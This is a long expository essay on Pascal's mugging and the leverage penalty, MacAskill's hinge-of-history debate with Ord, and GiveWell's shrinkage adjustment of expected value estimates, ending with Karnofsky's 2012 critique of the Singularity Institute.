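The penalty alone still leaves the mugger with a decent offer. If he promises to save 3↑↑↑3 lives for five dollars and the victim believes him with a probability of exactly 1/3↑↑↑3, paying saves one life on average, which is cheap. Yudkowsky jokes that the victim could haggle him down to a penny for one five-hundredth as many lives. The expected number of lives saved, summed over all such claims, is also infinite. A 1/N chance of saving N people is worth one life, a 1/(N+1) chance of saving N+1 people is worth another, and so on, as in the St Petersburg game.

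Yudkowsky therefore multiplied the leverage penalty by the old complexity penalty. If the complexity of the mugger's story gives it a prior of one in a billion before the leverage penalty, his offer is worth a billionth of a life, or five billion dollars per life saved. The complexity penalties of all possible stories add up to no more than 1, so the total is no longer infinite.

### Pascal's Muggle

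In May 2013 Yudkowsky described someone who applies the penalty and then gets good evidence for such a claim. A stranger offers to save a googolplex lives for five dollars and says that he runs the world as a computer simulation. The victim refuses, because the prior probability of the claim is one in a googolplex. The stranger's clothes then turn into black robes full of tiny galaxies, and a gap edged with blue fire opens in the sky, making people in the next street scream. The victim still refuses. Yudkowsky called this character Pascal's Muggle, after the Harry Potter word for people without magic.

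The refusal follows from the amount of evidence the claim would need. A likelihood ratio is how many times more probable an observation is if a claim is true than if it is false, and each doubling of the ratio counts as one bit of evidence. A prior of one in a million needs a ratio of about a million, or 20 bits, to reach even odds. A prior of one in a googolplex needs about 3.3 × 10¹⁰⁰ bits. Yudkowsky generously put the most evidence a human brain could take in over a century at a ratio of 10 to the power 10²⁶, which is far smaller than a googolplex. Well before the ratio reached a googolplex, it would be more likely that the victim's neurons had rearranged themselves at random to fake the whole scene.

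The same rule would also make the victim reject good physics. In the story, a colleague finds simple equations that explain dark energy and fit all the telescope data. But the equations imply that humanity's descendants could use dark energy to create a googolplex people. People alive now could prevent that by destroying themselves, which gives them leverage over a googolplex lives. The victim therefore concludes that the equations must be wrong.

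Yudkowsky noticed later that the victim's behaviour can be more sensible than the victim's beliefs. Bayes's theorem multiplies the prior odds by the likelihood ratio. If the prior is 1/N and the evidence has a ratio of a million, the new probability is about a million in N (so long as N is much larger than a million). The expected gain is then

N × 1,000,000/N = 1,000,000 lives

The victim should act as though a million lives were at stake, whether the stranger claimed a googolplex or 3↑↑↑3. After a complexity penalty of one in a billion, the offer saves an expected thousandth of a life, at a price of $5,000 per life. With this much evidence, the victim should therefore weigh paying the stranger against other uses of the money.

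A steeper penalty would not have this feature. If the prior fell as 1/N², the same evidence would give an expected gain of only a million divided by N lives. For a claim about 10⁸⁰ lives, the evidence would need a likelihood ratio of 10⁸⁰ for the expected gain to reach one life, so the victim would neither believe the claim nor act on it after seeing the hole in the sky. Hanson's counting argument supports only the 1/N penalty.

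Yudkowsky was still uneasy, because the victim hands over five dollars while insisting that the chance of doing any good is practically nil. He said that if he saw the sky split open himself, he would decide that he had been wrong to assign so small a prior. A person with well-calibrated beliefs who thinks the odds against something are 10¹⁰⁰ to one should practically never see evidence that favours it by ten billion to one. If they do, the more likely explanation is that their prior was wrong.

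The mugger can reply that if real evidence would change the victim's mind, the victim can imagine that evidence now and raise the probability today. Yudkowsky refused. He admitted that his position was logically inconsistent, but he thought a mind with limited computing power could accept some inconsistency. He insisted that the mugger actually produce the evidence.

Yudkowsky kept the combined penalty because he saw no other way to make expected utility sum to a finite value. Without it, each more extravagant hypothesis adds more to the sum than the last, and every choice of action depends on the most remote possibilities. Hanson agreed that a leverage factor seemed to deal with the basic problem, but he expected people to think of new scenarios that it could not handle. Yudkowsky first described the problem as "semi-open" and later changed this to "wide-open".

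### Evidence that a person is in a special position

The penalty is much easier to overcome when the claimed influence is on an ordinary scale. Yudkowsky supposed that the reachable universe could support about 10⁸⁰ centuries of life, and that its future depends on the hundred billion or so humans who have lived on Earth so far. By his rough way of counting responsibility, the prior probability of being one of those humans is about 10⁻⁶⁸. Overcoming that takes 226 bits of evidence. He thought people have that much, because if nearly all life in the history of the universe happens elsewhere or later, almost nobody sees what a person on Earth sees when looking around a room.

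Most of the improbability therefore lies in being an early human at all. Also claiming to be among the 10,000 people in history who contribute most to a project that saves the galaxies adds only another 23 bits, since 10,000 out of a hundred billion is one in ten million.

Those 23 bits can still be hard to get. Suppose that 1,000 people out of eight billion will settle how governments control some dangerous technology. The prior of being one of them is 1 in 8 million. If 80,000 others wrongly believe they are among the 1,000, then holding the belief has a likelihood ratio of about 100,000 and raises the probability to only a little over 1 percent. A seat in the meeting where ministers decide is far better evidence, because few of the 80,000 have one.

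Yudkowsky warned against stopping at the first step. Anyone who puts themselves in the category of "people who think they are important", and then dismisses all further evidence because deluded people have evidence too, can never find out that they are right. But the warning only helps someone who has further evidence, and confidence and hard work don't count because they don't distinguish the 1,000 from the 80,000.

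He also allowed that we might be living in a simulation. If our descendants run 10²⁰ simulations of early Earth for every real one, most people with our experiences are in a simulation, and their average influence is correspondingly smaller. He thought the penalty didn't require anyone to believe they were in a simulation when the stakes were as small as 10⁸⁰.

### Bystanders, copies and bananas

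A reader of Yudkowsky's essay asked about the other people in the street. They hear the mugger's claim but have no leverage of their own, so perhaps they can believe him while the victim can't. Perhaps they would even stop each other from helping, since anyone who interfered would make the mugger's story incredible. This would be absurd, because everybody in the street has the same evidence.

Being a bystander is improbable too. If at most twenty people are within earshot of each person who controls N fates, a random person's chance of being such a bystander is at most about 20/N, or twenty times the chance of being the victim. Hanson's rule is better understood as a penalty on being in a rare position, whether or not the person there has any power. Another reader compared the victim to the winner of a planet-wide lottery who meets a man claiming to be the lottery's representative. If pranksters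 dressed as representatives vastly outnumber the real one, the winner has good reason to doubt him, and so does everyone watching.

Other readers looked for threats that involve few people. A mugger could promise 3↑↑↑3 years of happiness to a single victim, who would then not be one member of a vast crowd. The penalty can cover this case if it counts stretches of life instead of people. The victim faces the choice near the start of a life of 3↑↑↑3 years, and a random moment in that life is very unlikely to come so early. This makes the penalty stranger, because the victim has to doubt being near the start of a very long life.

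Alex Mennen argued on the forum LessWrong that nobody really holds the tiny probabilities that the penalty requires. Suppose the mugger opens the sky and adds that, if his story is true, some unlikely and unrelated claim is also true. Someone offered good odds on that claim would be tempted to bet on it, but a person who honestly gave the mugger's story a probability of a billion in 3↑↑↑3 would ignore the tip.

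Mennen also rejected Yudkowsky's refusal to learn from imagined evidence. If a person thinks there is a one-in-a-trillion chance of seeing the sky open, and would then give the mugger a 1 in 1,000 chance of being honest, consistency requires a probability of at least 10⁻¹⁵ today that the mugger is honest. With 3↑↑↑3 lives at stake, the expected number saved would still be enormous. Mennen concluded that people refuse the mugger because the value they place on lives is bounded.

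Mennen's clearest example compares a certain future with 10¹⁰⁰ happy people to a gamble with a 10 percent chance of 10¹⁰² happy people and a 90 percent chance of immediate extinction. If value is proportional to the number of lives, the gamble is ten times better, but he expected almost everyone to think it crazy. A leverage penalty doesn't change this result, because the probabilities are stipulated and none of them is tiny, so anyone who dislikes the gamble needs another reason to refuse it.

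Mennen's remaining objection was that the penalty is wrong even for someone who values every life equally. They could choose a policy for everyone who thinks exactly as they do. Suppose they have N copies, and a real "Matrix Lord" will approach one copy and kill the rest if that one doesn't pay. A policy of paying then saves about N lives. No copy needs to estimate its chance of being approached, so the calculation doesn't include the factor of 1/N.

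Critics replied that there might equally be N copies and no Matrix Lord, only ordinary liars. If liars approach one copy in ten billion, the policy of paying costs five dollars for each of N/10¹⁰ copies. The value of the lives at stake is also proportional to N, so N cancels and the size of the mugger's claim again makes no difference. If a life is valued at ten million dollars, paying is the better policy only if the world with a Matrix Lord is more than one twenty-quadrillionth as likely as the world with only liars.

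In a follow-up, *More on the linear utility hypothesis and the leverage prior*, Mennen called this a good point and extended the argument. There might be N² copies, with N of them meeting a real Matrix Lord who controls N others, and that possibility outweighs the liars. But there might also be N² copies and only liars, which outweighs it in turn, until someone suggests N³ copies with N² real encounters. The verdict flips at every step and never settles, like the running total of 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 + …. Mennen concluded that valuing lives in proportion to their number, without limit, can't determine whether to pay, because it isn't compatible with any coherent set of preferences.

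Part of this dispute concerns how people should reason about which person they are. The penalty relies on the self-sampling assumption, which treats a person as a random draw from the people in each possible world. Suppose that a fair coin decides whether a world contains one person or two. Self-sampling leaves the chance of the two-person world at one half, while the rival self-indication assumption favours worlds with more people and makes it two thirds. If everyone in the world places the same bet and all their winnings and losses count equally, it is worth risking up to $2 each to win $1 on there being two people, as self-indication implies. Mennen pointed out that a person who cares about total lives should therefore use self-indication, which doesn't give the 1/N discount. If the expected number of people is infinite, self-indication doesn't produce definite probabilities.

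The writer Zvi Mowshowitz defended an answer that needs no penalty on belief. He would refuse the mugger at first, though he thought the chance that the story was true was much higher than five in a googolplex, because paying everyone who named a huge number would encourage more people to do it. Robbers, similarly, carry guns instead of bananas because people hand over money when threatened with guns. He would pay once the sky opened, because someone who can tear open the sky has easier ways of getting five dollars and so gains nothing by lying.

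Mowshowitz split the penalty into two rules that seem useful in ordinary life. The first is not to reward a speaker for naming a larger number when nobody can check it. The second is to use Bayes's theorem properly, since apparent great leverage is much more common than actual great leverage. He thought a person could still care far more about 20,000 birds than 2,000 if the figure came from mathematics that others could check.

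Yudkowsky replied that, for an agent without a leverage penalty, even a tiny chance of a googolplex lives outweighs any harm from being exploited. Mennen made much the same point, and added that hardly anyone would try the trick on a person known to fall for it. Mowshowitz answered that his decision is linked to those of similar people in other worlds, including any worlds that the mugger controls, and that they can't all be the one who saves a googolplex others. This is close to Hanson's counting argument, applied to decisions instead of beliefs. Mowshowitz's rule about large numbers is good advice for people who already have a reason to ignore the remotest possibilities, but it doesn't provide that reason.

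### Disbelief as a starting assumption

Another complaint about the penalty is that a probability should describe the world as accurately as possible, so it seems wrong to lower one because of the actions it would lead to. Philosophers call a flat refusal to believe in such stakes "dogmatic", usually as a criticism.

A later essay on the Effective Altruism Forum defends the refusal under that name. It proposes a prior that falls in proportion to the size of the effect a person could have and is zero for infinite effects. The person assumes this prior before looking at any evidence, rather than learning it from past experience. It blocks the argument that nobody can rule out some enormous consequence, but still lets someone act on positive evidence for a small chance. For example, it still allows voting, because the chance of deciding an election falls only in proportion to the number of people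 affected.

The essay's main argument is a comparison with Occam's razor. Suppose a coin has landed heads 99 times in a row. Someone who began by treating every sequence of 100 tosses as equally likely must still give heads a one-half chance on the next toss, because the two remaining sequences are equally likely. To learn anything from the 99 heads, a person has to assume from the start that simple patterns are more probable. Experience can't justify that assumption without circularity, yet everybody makes it. The essay argues that if people may assume simplicity because they couldn't learn without it, they may also assume modest stakes because they couldn't make decisions without it.

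A commenter pointed out that many assumptions other than Occam's razor would also allow learning, including one that favours simplicity everywhere except in a single complicated case. Usefulness therefore doesn't justify choosing Occam's razor over these alternatives, or a penalty of 1/N over one of 1/N². The defence is stronger if Hanson's counting argument supplies the rate and usefulness is only the reason for trusting it.

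Assigning zero probability to infinite effects is harder to defend, because no evidence could raise it. The author replied that a probability describes how a person will act, so zero means only that the person won't let such scenarios influence decisions. If so, the zero is really a decision rule, though it is called a probability. The author also conceded that the method doesn't help someone who knows the probabilities for certain. It avoids extreme gambles in practice but leaves the underlying theory as fanatical as before.

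### The most influential people ever

The 1/N argument bears on practical choices when people claim that their own century will decide everything that comes after it. The Oxford philosopher William MacAskill examined that claim in *Are we living at the most influential time in history?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum (MacAskill, 2019). He defined one time as more influential than another if an altruist concerned with the long-run future would rather give extra resources to a like-minded person living at the first time than at the second. The resources must go to direct work, not investment. Influence in this sense depends on knowledge as well as opportunity. Hunter-gatherers may have had great power to speed up technology, but they had no way of knowing that this mattered.

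MacAskill gave civilisation a 0.01 percent chance of lasting a trillion years. Its expected lifetime is then a million centuries, so the prior that any one century is the most influential is one in a million. Later centuries have less future left to influence, so he spread the probability over the first tenth of the total, which raised the prior to 1 in 100,000. In 2020 he restated the rule more carefully, saying that if civilisation lasts n centuries, the prior that this one is the most influential is 1/n.

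Raising a probability from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10 takes a likelihood ratio of about 10,000, he said. A clinical trial that just reaches the usual standard of statistical significance has a ratio of around 3, and statisticians regard 100 as decisive. The arguments that this century is special are informal, concern the future, and had received little criticism from outsiders. One is that AI will soon become far more capable than people, and that whoever or whatever controls it then will determine the rest of history.

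MacAskill reached a similar result by asking how often people would wrongly think they lived at the most important time in history. The birth of Christianity, the Reformation, the Industrial Revolution and the world wars could all have seemed decisive to those who lived through them. If even one ordinary century in a hundred seems decisive, that appearance has a likelihood ratio of at most 100, which raises a probability of 1 in 100,000 to only 1 in 1,000. He compared concluding that one lives at the most important time to dealing a pack of cards in perfect order. Every order is equally unlikely from a shuffled pack, but a perfect order suggests that nobody shuffled it. In the same way, the conclusion suggests a mistake in the reasoning. Taking other considerations into account, he put the probability between 0.1 and 1 percent, and called these figures very made-up.

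This differs from Yudkowsky's case in the kind of evidence it needs. Looking around a room gives a person excellent evidence that they live early in history, but much weaker evidence about whether early people can steer what follows.

The philosopher Toby Ord replied in the comments that the argument depended mostly on its prior, and that the prior was the wrong one. Some decisive events, such as extinction or a permanent lock-in of one set of values, can happen only once, and an early one rules out all later ones. The chance that such an event first happens in a given century should therefore decline over time. Ord used a rule that goes back to Laplace. If an event has some fixed but unknown chance of happening in each period and hasn't happened in n periods, the chance that it happens in the next is 1/(n+2). Our species has existed for about 2,000 centuries, which gives a chance of 1 in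 2,002.

Ord preferred to measure time by the number of people who have lived. About one in twenty of all the people who have ever lived is alive today, so by this measure the next century is about a twentieth of human history, and the prior is about 5 percent. A variant that gives more weight to very low and very high chances lowers it to 2.5 percent.

The table shows the likelihood ratio needed to raise each prior to 10 percent, and the probability that would result from evidence with a likelihood ratio of 100. The calculation uses odds. A prior of 1 in 20 is odds of 1 to 19, and 10 percent is odds of 1 to 9, so the ratio needed is 19/9, or about 2.1.

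| Prior | Likelihood ratio needed to reach 10% | Probability after evidence with a ratio of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 (MacAskill, all centuries) | 111,111 | 0.01% |
| 1 in 100,000 (MacAskill, first tenth) | 11,111 | 0.1% |
| 1 in 2,002 (Ord, by centuries) | 222 | 4.8% |
| 1 in 40 (Ord, by people, variant) | 4.3 | 72% |
| 1 in 20 (Ord, by people) | 2.1 | 84% |

With Ord's highest prior, evidence as strong as that from a single clinical trial is enough to raise the probability above 10 percent. Two people who agree completely about the evidence can reach probabilities of 0.1 percent and 84 percent because their priors differ.

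MacAskill replied that Ord's rule was about a different claim. A lock-in might happen this century without anyone now being able to affect it, and what matters for decisions is whether present people have the most influence. Under Laplace's rule, the first human would give a 50 percent chance to a claim such as "I am the strongest person ever", even while expecting billions of successors. The rule's probabilities also do not sum to one. If there will be exactly three people, the rule gives a total probability of only three quarters that any of them is the most influential, although one of them must be.

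Ord accepted that the rule doesn't suit ordinary superlatives. He would use it only where nobody knows how many people there will be, or where an early event prevents later ones. He also objected that MacAskill's prior implied, before any evidence, that extinction or lock-in in the next century was almost impossible. That low probability depended on assuming a very long future.

Under Ord's prior, which applies Laplace's rule by century, there was only a 1 in 2,001 chance that the decisive event would not have happened in the 2,000 centuries so far. Ord admitted that this counted against the prior but did not quite rule it out. A commenter suggested that so many uneventful centuries were a reason to move towards priors on which such events are very rare.

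Another commenter found a more important limit, which is that Ord's prior makes great influence fairly likely, but mostly in worlds where the future is short. The chance of influence over a future with 2ᵏ times as many people as have lived so far is only about 1 in 2ᵏ. Ord replied that the size of such a future makes up for its improbability, so each larger scale adds the same expected number of people and the total is infinite. The commenter recognised this as a version of the St Petersburg paradox, and noted that any upper limit on the future population makes the total modest. Ord therefore answers MacAskill on the probability of a decisive event, but the case for a vast expected influence again depends on an unbounded sum.

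Carl Shulman, a researcher whom MacAskill had credited as an influence on the post, gave reasons to expect influence to fall over time, even without a special prior. Each person has a larger share of the influence when there are fewer people. And if the chance of extinction or lock-in is one in a thousand per year, one or the other will almost certainly happen long before a million years have passed. MacAskill called this a really important comment and said he should have included the point. But he replied that influence might be close to zero until some distant time when people understand its effects, and that a small population doesn't help anyone who can't affect the outcome.

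*Are we living at the hinge of history?* (MacAskill, 2022), the published version of the argument, asks whether we are among the very most influential people out of an astronomical number who will ever live, and finds it quite unlikely. In *Some initial thoughts on “Are We Living At The Hinge Of History”?*, Ben Snodin regretted that the paper gives no real figures for the probability before or after the evidence. That is a serious gap, because the choice of prior can change the answer by a factor of several hundred. *The Hinge of History Hypothesis* (Mogensen, 2022), a reply to MacAskill, argued that his definition of influence was ambiguous in important ways and criticised both of his main arguments, the argument from priors and the argument that influence has grown with knowledge. According to the second argument, someone in 1600 would have done better to pass resources on to us, and we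 may do better to pass them on to our successors.

MacAskill's practical question was whether to spend now or save. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of his paper notes that a dollar growing at 5 percent a year becomes about $17,000 in 200 years, so waiting pays well unless the present offers unusually good opportunities. But a low probability that this is the most influential time doesn't settle how much to spend on present risks. In the original post, MacAskill thought it plausible that altruists should invest significant resources in whatever would be best if it were, whether they gave that a 30 percent chance or only 0.1 percent.

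## 2011 to 2016: scepticism towards an organisation's own estimate of its leverage

Hanson's penalty comes from counting how few people can have great influence. In GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (August 2011), Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator, argued for a similar discount because estimates contain errors. Many people had told GiveWell that charities working to prevent human extinction must be the best to support, because the stakes are so high that "any imaginable probability of success" would be enough.

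Karnofsky accepted expected value as a goal but objected to a common way of estimating it, in which someone multiplies several guesses together, admits that the result is very rough, and takes it literally anyway because it seems as likely to be too low as too high. In 2010 William MacAskill, then called Will Crouch, had used this kind of reasoning to argue for a deworming charity. A published estimate put the cost of deworming at $3.40 per year of healthy life. He said that even if the charity wasted the 26 percent of its budget not spent on deworming, the cost would be only $4.60, which was still excellent. He allowed for waste but took the $3.40 for granted. GiveWell soon found major problems in one of the most prominent sources of such estimates, as Karnofsky reported in a follow-up GiveWell post, *Maximizing cost-effectiveness via critical inquiry*.

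Most people discount ratings based on few reviews when they choose a restaurant, preferring one with 200 reviews averaging 4.75 stars to one with three reviews averaging 5. The beer-rating site BeerAdvocate does this with a formula that adds ten imaginary reviews, at the site's average of 3.66, to each beer's real ones. A beer with three five-star reviews scores 3.97, and a beer with 200 reviews averaging 4.75 scores 4.70.

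### Shrinking an estimate

The same idea works for charities. Suppose that the true values of the actions open to a donor follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) centred on zero, with variance s². An estimate x is the true value plus a random error, which follows a bell curve of its own with variance e². Bayes's theorem then gives a weighted average of the estimate and the prior mean of zero, in which the weight on each is one divided by its variance:

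adjusted value = (x/e² + 0/s²) / (1/e² + 1/s²) = x · s²/(s² + e²)

Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, did the mathematics for GiveWell's adjustment. If the prior has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, an estimate of 10 is adjusted to 8 when the standard deviation of its error is 0.5. The adjusted value is 5 when the error's standard deviation is 1, and about 0.1 when it is 10.

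Karnofsky applied the formula to Pascal's mugging by letting the error e grow with the size of the claim. When someone claims a value of x on almost no evidence, the truth could easily be zero or 2x, so e is about as large as x. With s equal to 1, the adjusted value is x/(1 + x²). The table compares this with a flat discount, in which the victim assumes a 99.99 percent chance that the claim is worthless.

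| Claimed value | After a flat 99.99% discount | After shrinkage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 0.001 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 1,000,000 | 100 | 0.000001 |

A mugger can overcome the flat discount by naming a bigger number, but after shrinkage a bigger number makes his offer worse. Shrinkage is also stricter than Hanson's penalty, under which an offer to save a million lives is worth as much as an offer to save a thousand.

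A large claim can still keep much of its value after adjustment if good evidence supports it. Suppose ten estimates with independent errors all put an action's value at 10, each with an error of 10. Averaging them divides the error variance by ten, and the adjusted value rises from 0.1 to 0.9. A hundred such estimates raise it to 5. Ten colleagues who share the same assumptions provide little more evidence than one, because their errors are not independent.

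Karnofsky didn't expect anyone to put real numbers into the formula, because nobody can say what s is. It might describe deworming charities, health charities or everything people do to help others. A commenter, David Barry, showed how much the choice of s matters. He took an estimate of $100 per life saved and assumed that the charity was among the best 5 percent of its kind. If the middle 95 percent of those charities differ in cost by a factor of 10,000, the typical one saves a life for about $4,500. If they differ by only a factor of ten, the typical cost is $260.

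Toby Ord agreed in the comments that donors should adjust their estimates, and compared the adjustment to interpreting an IQ score. Someone who scores 150 once will probably score lower next time, because most people score near 100. He thought the dispute was only about how to calculate expected value correctly. Amodei replied that the practical objection was more fundamental. He saw something "dangerously seductive" in writing down probabilities, because people who know better still end up putting them into formulas.

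### Why the best-looking option disappoints

GiveWell's formula adjusts one estimate at a time, but planners usually compare several options and choose the one with the highest estimate. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The optimizer's curse*, showed that this choice produces an overestimate on average, even if every estimate is unbiased. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry on the *Optimizer's curse* quotes their simplest case, in which three options are all worth zero and each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate averages 0.85, so whoever chooses that option should expect to be disappointed by that amount.

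The expected disappointment grows with the number of options. The highest of ten such estimates averages about 1.5, and the highest of a hundred about 2.5. The disappointment shrinks if one option really is better than the rest, though less quickly than Smith and Winkler first thought. Their *Correction to “The Optimizer's Curse”* (2007) fixes an error in their simulation, which raises the expected disappointment from 0.22 to 0.54 when the three true values are one standard deviation of error apart.

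The statistician Andrew Gelman, who published on the same problem in 2007, stresses in *The optimizer's curse* (2026) that the optimiser's mistake is expecting the choice to turn out as well as its estimate, not the choice itself. He is right when all the options have equally large errors, because the formula then shrinks every estimate by the same factor and leaves the ranking unchanged. When some estimates are much rougher than others, the ranking can be wrong too.

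The blogger titotal simulated this case in *The best cause will disappoint you* (2026). An evaluator compares 15 "grounded" projects with 15 "speculative" ones. Both kinds are equally good on average, and the true number of lives saved per million dollars has a standard deviation of 100. The errors in the estimates have a standard deviation of 50 for the grounded projects and 200 for the speculative ones. An evaluator who picked the highest estimate chose a speculative project 93 percent of the time, and was usually wrong. Always funding the grounded project with the highest estimate saved nearly twice as many lives.

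The shrinkage formula multiplies grounded estimates by 0.8 and speculative ones by 0.2, so an estimate of 250 lives becomes 200 for a grounded project and 50 for a speculative one. After this adjustment, the evaluator chose a grounded project 90 percent of the time and was right in about three cases out of four.

However, titotal warns that this result depends on assuming the same spread of true values for both kinds of project. If the true values of the speculative projects varied four times as much as those of the grounded ones, the formula would multiply both kinds of estimate by 0.8. People who work on extinction risks can argue that their projects do vary this much, since a successful one would do far more good than any malaria programme. Still, the least understood option has the largest errors and so tends to rank first. Planners who compare AI scenarios have this problem whenever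 they estimate leverage for the scenario they know least about.

People who worked on AI risk knew about the curse. In *The Optimizer’s Curse and How to Beat It* (2011), Luke Muehlhauser recommended Smith and Winkler's remedy, which is to start from a prior and adjust each estimate towards it. Muehlhauser became executive director of the Singularity Institute, the AI safety charity that Yudkowsky co-founded. Coverage Critic's *The Optimizer’s Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* (2019) noted that Karnofsky had described much the same problem without naming it, and questioned whether the remedy works in practice.

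Karnofsky's own later answer, which he called cluster thinking, was less mathematical. A person weighs several perspectives and limits the influence of each. In his example, quoted in a comment on the forum copy of *The best cause will disappoint you*, a weakly supported argument that animal welfare is 100,000 times as promising a cause as global poverty gets no more weight than a similar argument that it is ten times as promising. The limit works like Cramer's cap on the value of prizes, but applies to arguments.

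### Thin tails and fat tails

The most detailed reply to Karnofsky was Steven Kaas's *Bayesian Adjustment Does Not Defeat Existential Risk Charity* (2013). The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), formerly the Singularity Institute, paid for the work, and one of its staff supervised it. Kaas said that the brief left him free to write whatever he thought was accurate. His essay deserves to be judged on its arguments, but MIRI had an obvious interest in its conclusion.

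Kaas began with an example that supports Karnofsky. A charity wants to invent "metawidgets", which have a 49.99 percent chance of being impossible and so worth nothing, a 50 percent chance of being mildly useful and worth 1, and a 0.01 percent chance of curing lung cancer and being worth 100. A study gives the right answer half the time and otherwise gives one of the three answers at random. If the study's answer is 100, a cure becomes about four times as likely, but the expected value rises only from 0.51 to 0.54 because a cure was so unlikely to begin with.

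Kaas objected that Karnofsky's prior made large effects almost impossible from the start. On a bell curve, the probability density ten standard deviations from the centre is about 5 × 10²¹ times lower than at the centre. Kaas imagined a magic coin that always lands heads if the future is vast and people can protect it, and is otherwise fair. Most people would be convinced after a few dozen heads. Someone who started with odds of 1 to 5 × 10²¹ would need about 72 in a row to reach even odds.

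He also quoted Carl Shulman, who had pointed out that vaccinating people in poor countries saves lives hundreds of times more cheaply than typical charity in rich ones. A normal prior makes such discoveries extremely unlikely, yet people have made them, so a normal distribution is the wrong shape for the prior, at least for charities.

Karnofsky had said that his argument would also work if the logarithm of a charity's value followed a bell curve. This log-normal prior is more realistic, because charities often differ by factors of ten or a hundred, but it changes the result. If the prior and the error both have a standard deviation of one factor of ten, the formula halves the logarithm of each estimate. A claim to be 100 times better than a typical charity shrinks to 10 times, and a claim of a million times shrinks to 1,000 times. A further correction, which Kaas explains, multiplies all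 these results by the same constant. Larger claims are discounted more, but they still count for more than smaller ones unless the error, measured in factors of ten, grows with the claim.

Some quantities have fatter tails than this, so extreme values are less rare. Under a power law, the chance of a value of at least X is proportional to X^−α, and a smaller α means a fatter tail. Suppose every charity saves at least ten lives per million dollars. The table multiplies the size of each claim by the prior chance that a charity is at least that good. The product roughly measures how much the claim counts before anyone looks at the evidence.

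| α | Claim of 10 lives | Claim of 1,000 lives | Claim of 100,000 lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 1.5 | 10 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 10 | 0.1 | 0.001 |

When α is below 1, larger claims always count for more, the expected value is infinite and the mugger's argument works again. When α is exactly 1, the prior falls at the same rate as Hanson's penalty. Kaas used an α of 1.5. He supposed that international aid is said to save 1,000 lives per million dollars and existential risk work 100,000. The prior chances are then one in a thousand and one in a million.

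The larger claim, at one in a million, needs only ten times as much evidence as the smaller one to count equally. Kaas thought that was achievable. Most of the million charities are obviously not attempting anything of the kind, so knowing what a charity works on rules out nearly all of them. Everyday evidence also overcomes long odds. The prior odds against a person in a foreign city being a particular old friend may be billions to one, yet a good look at their face is enough to recognise them.

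Ord had already objected that a normal or log-normal prior was wrong for Pascal's mugging, "for very good reasons" that he didn't go into. A commenter on *How much do you believe your results*, another essay about shrinkage, makes a similar objection for charities in general. The commenter argues that shrinkage matters when the errors are about as large as the real differences between projects, and that this is almost never the case with fat tails, because the best projects are so much better than the rest.

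Karnofsky agreed that the tail of the prior mattered most, and thought the crucial question was whether the chance of an impact of at least X falls faster than X rises. He believed it does under any reasonable prior. We can't determine from history how much faster it falls. The success of vaccines is good evidence that some projects are hundreds of times better than others, but it is little help in judging whether any are billions of times better, as arguments from the far future require them to be.

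### What Karnofsky conceded

Kaas also tried to show that existential risk work did well even without counting future generations. He used an estimate, from a talk by Anna Salamon of the Singularity Institute, that a dollar spent on AI risk research saves about eight people alive today. That is roughly ten cents per life, compared with about $1,000 for international aid. Aid would be as good only if the chance that Salamon's estimate is right were no more than one in 10,000.

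This argument is weak because it assumes that either the estimate is right or the research does nothing. It leaves out the possibility that the research does harm, which could cancel the gain, and its most important number comes from an organisation that would receive the money. Kaas mentioned both problems in his conclusion, writing that organisations probably overestimate their own effectiveness systematically and that someone would have to check that extra money wasn't making things worse. Shrinkage doesn't correct this systematic bias. The formula assumes that errors are as likely to be too low as too high, so it doesn't lower estimates enough when they come from people who benefit from a high figure.

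Karnofsky replied in the comments that he was arguing against charities that rely on the size of the stakes without making a strong case for their own impact, and had never claimed to have refuted existential risk charity in general. He thought he and Kaas agreed on this and differed mainly over how strong the case had to be and whether MIRI had made it.

He also said that Kaas had misunderstood the prior, which described how good an action is compared with other actions, not how many lives it saves. Suppose one project has a 10⁻¹⁰ chance of saving 10³⁰ lives and another has a 50 percent chance of saving one. A person whose life is saved goes on to affect others, and through them has some tiny chance of affecting the whole future. If ordinary good deeds therefore have astronomical stakes too, the first project's advantage may be much smaller than these numbers suggest.

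Kaas had made what he admitted was a rough estimate of one such effect, how much a saved life adds to economic growth and so hastens the settlement of space. The effect was tiny. By his figures, aid would do as much good as work to prevent extinction only if a billion dollars spent on that work had about a one-in-trillions chance of preventing a catastrophe. He allowed that economic growth might also make extinction more or less likely, but thought it would be a major coincidence if saving lives in poor countries were also the best way to make the future safer. Karnofsky's reply depends on the unmeasured effects of ordinary charity being very large, and nobody in the exchange showed that they are.

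### The Singularity Institute in 2012

Karnofsky had already considered the Singularity Institute, an organisation that claimed great leverage over AI. GiveWell (2010) had described the risks and upsides of AI as "enormous" but did not regard the institute as a strong opportunity for donors. Karnofsky gave his reasons for this view at length in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* in May 2012.

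The Institute expected someone to eventually build an AI far more capable than people, which would reshape the world to suit whatever goal its programmers had given it. The Institute therefore wanted to work out a "Friendly" goal in advance. Karnofsky thought this plan was dangerous. He put the chance of disaster above 90 percent even if a hundred of the world's best-qualified people had checked the proof that the goal was safe, reasoning that complicated plans usually fail when they can't be tested first.

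He also thought that the Institute had overlooked a safer design. Google Maps works out the best route and displays it, but doesn't drive the car. An advanced AI could likewise be a "tool" that gives advice rather than an "agent" that acts on it. He expected this to be the normal way of building AI. He was wrong about that, because AI companies have since built agents that carry out long tasks by themselves, though the Institute had in mind a different kind of agent, with one explicit goal.

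His remaining objection was that the Institute's scenario required many things to happen in a particular way. He thought it more than 90 percent likely that its distinction between Friendly and unfriendly goals would turn out to be irrelevant or nonsensical. If the Institute's work affected the risk of extinction at all, he expected it to increase the risk.

Karnofsky disputed D, the chance of making the difference, rather than V, the stakes. He thought D was small and probably negative. He also noted that the organisation had few impressive endorsements and had passed up chances to test its abilities on something outsiders could judge. In 2009, when its budget was $541,080, it lost $118,803 to theft. He warned that donors who imagine a charity's prospects tend to think of the charities they have heard of, which are mostly the successful ones.

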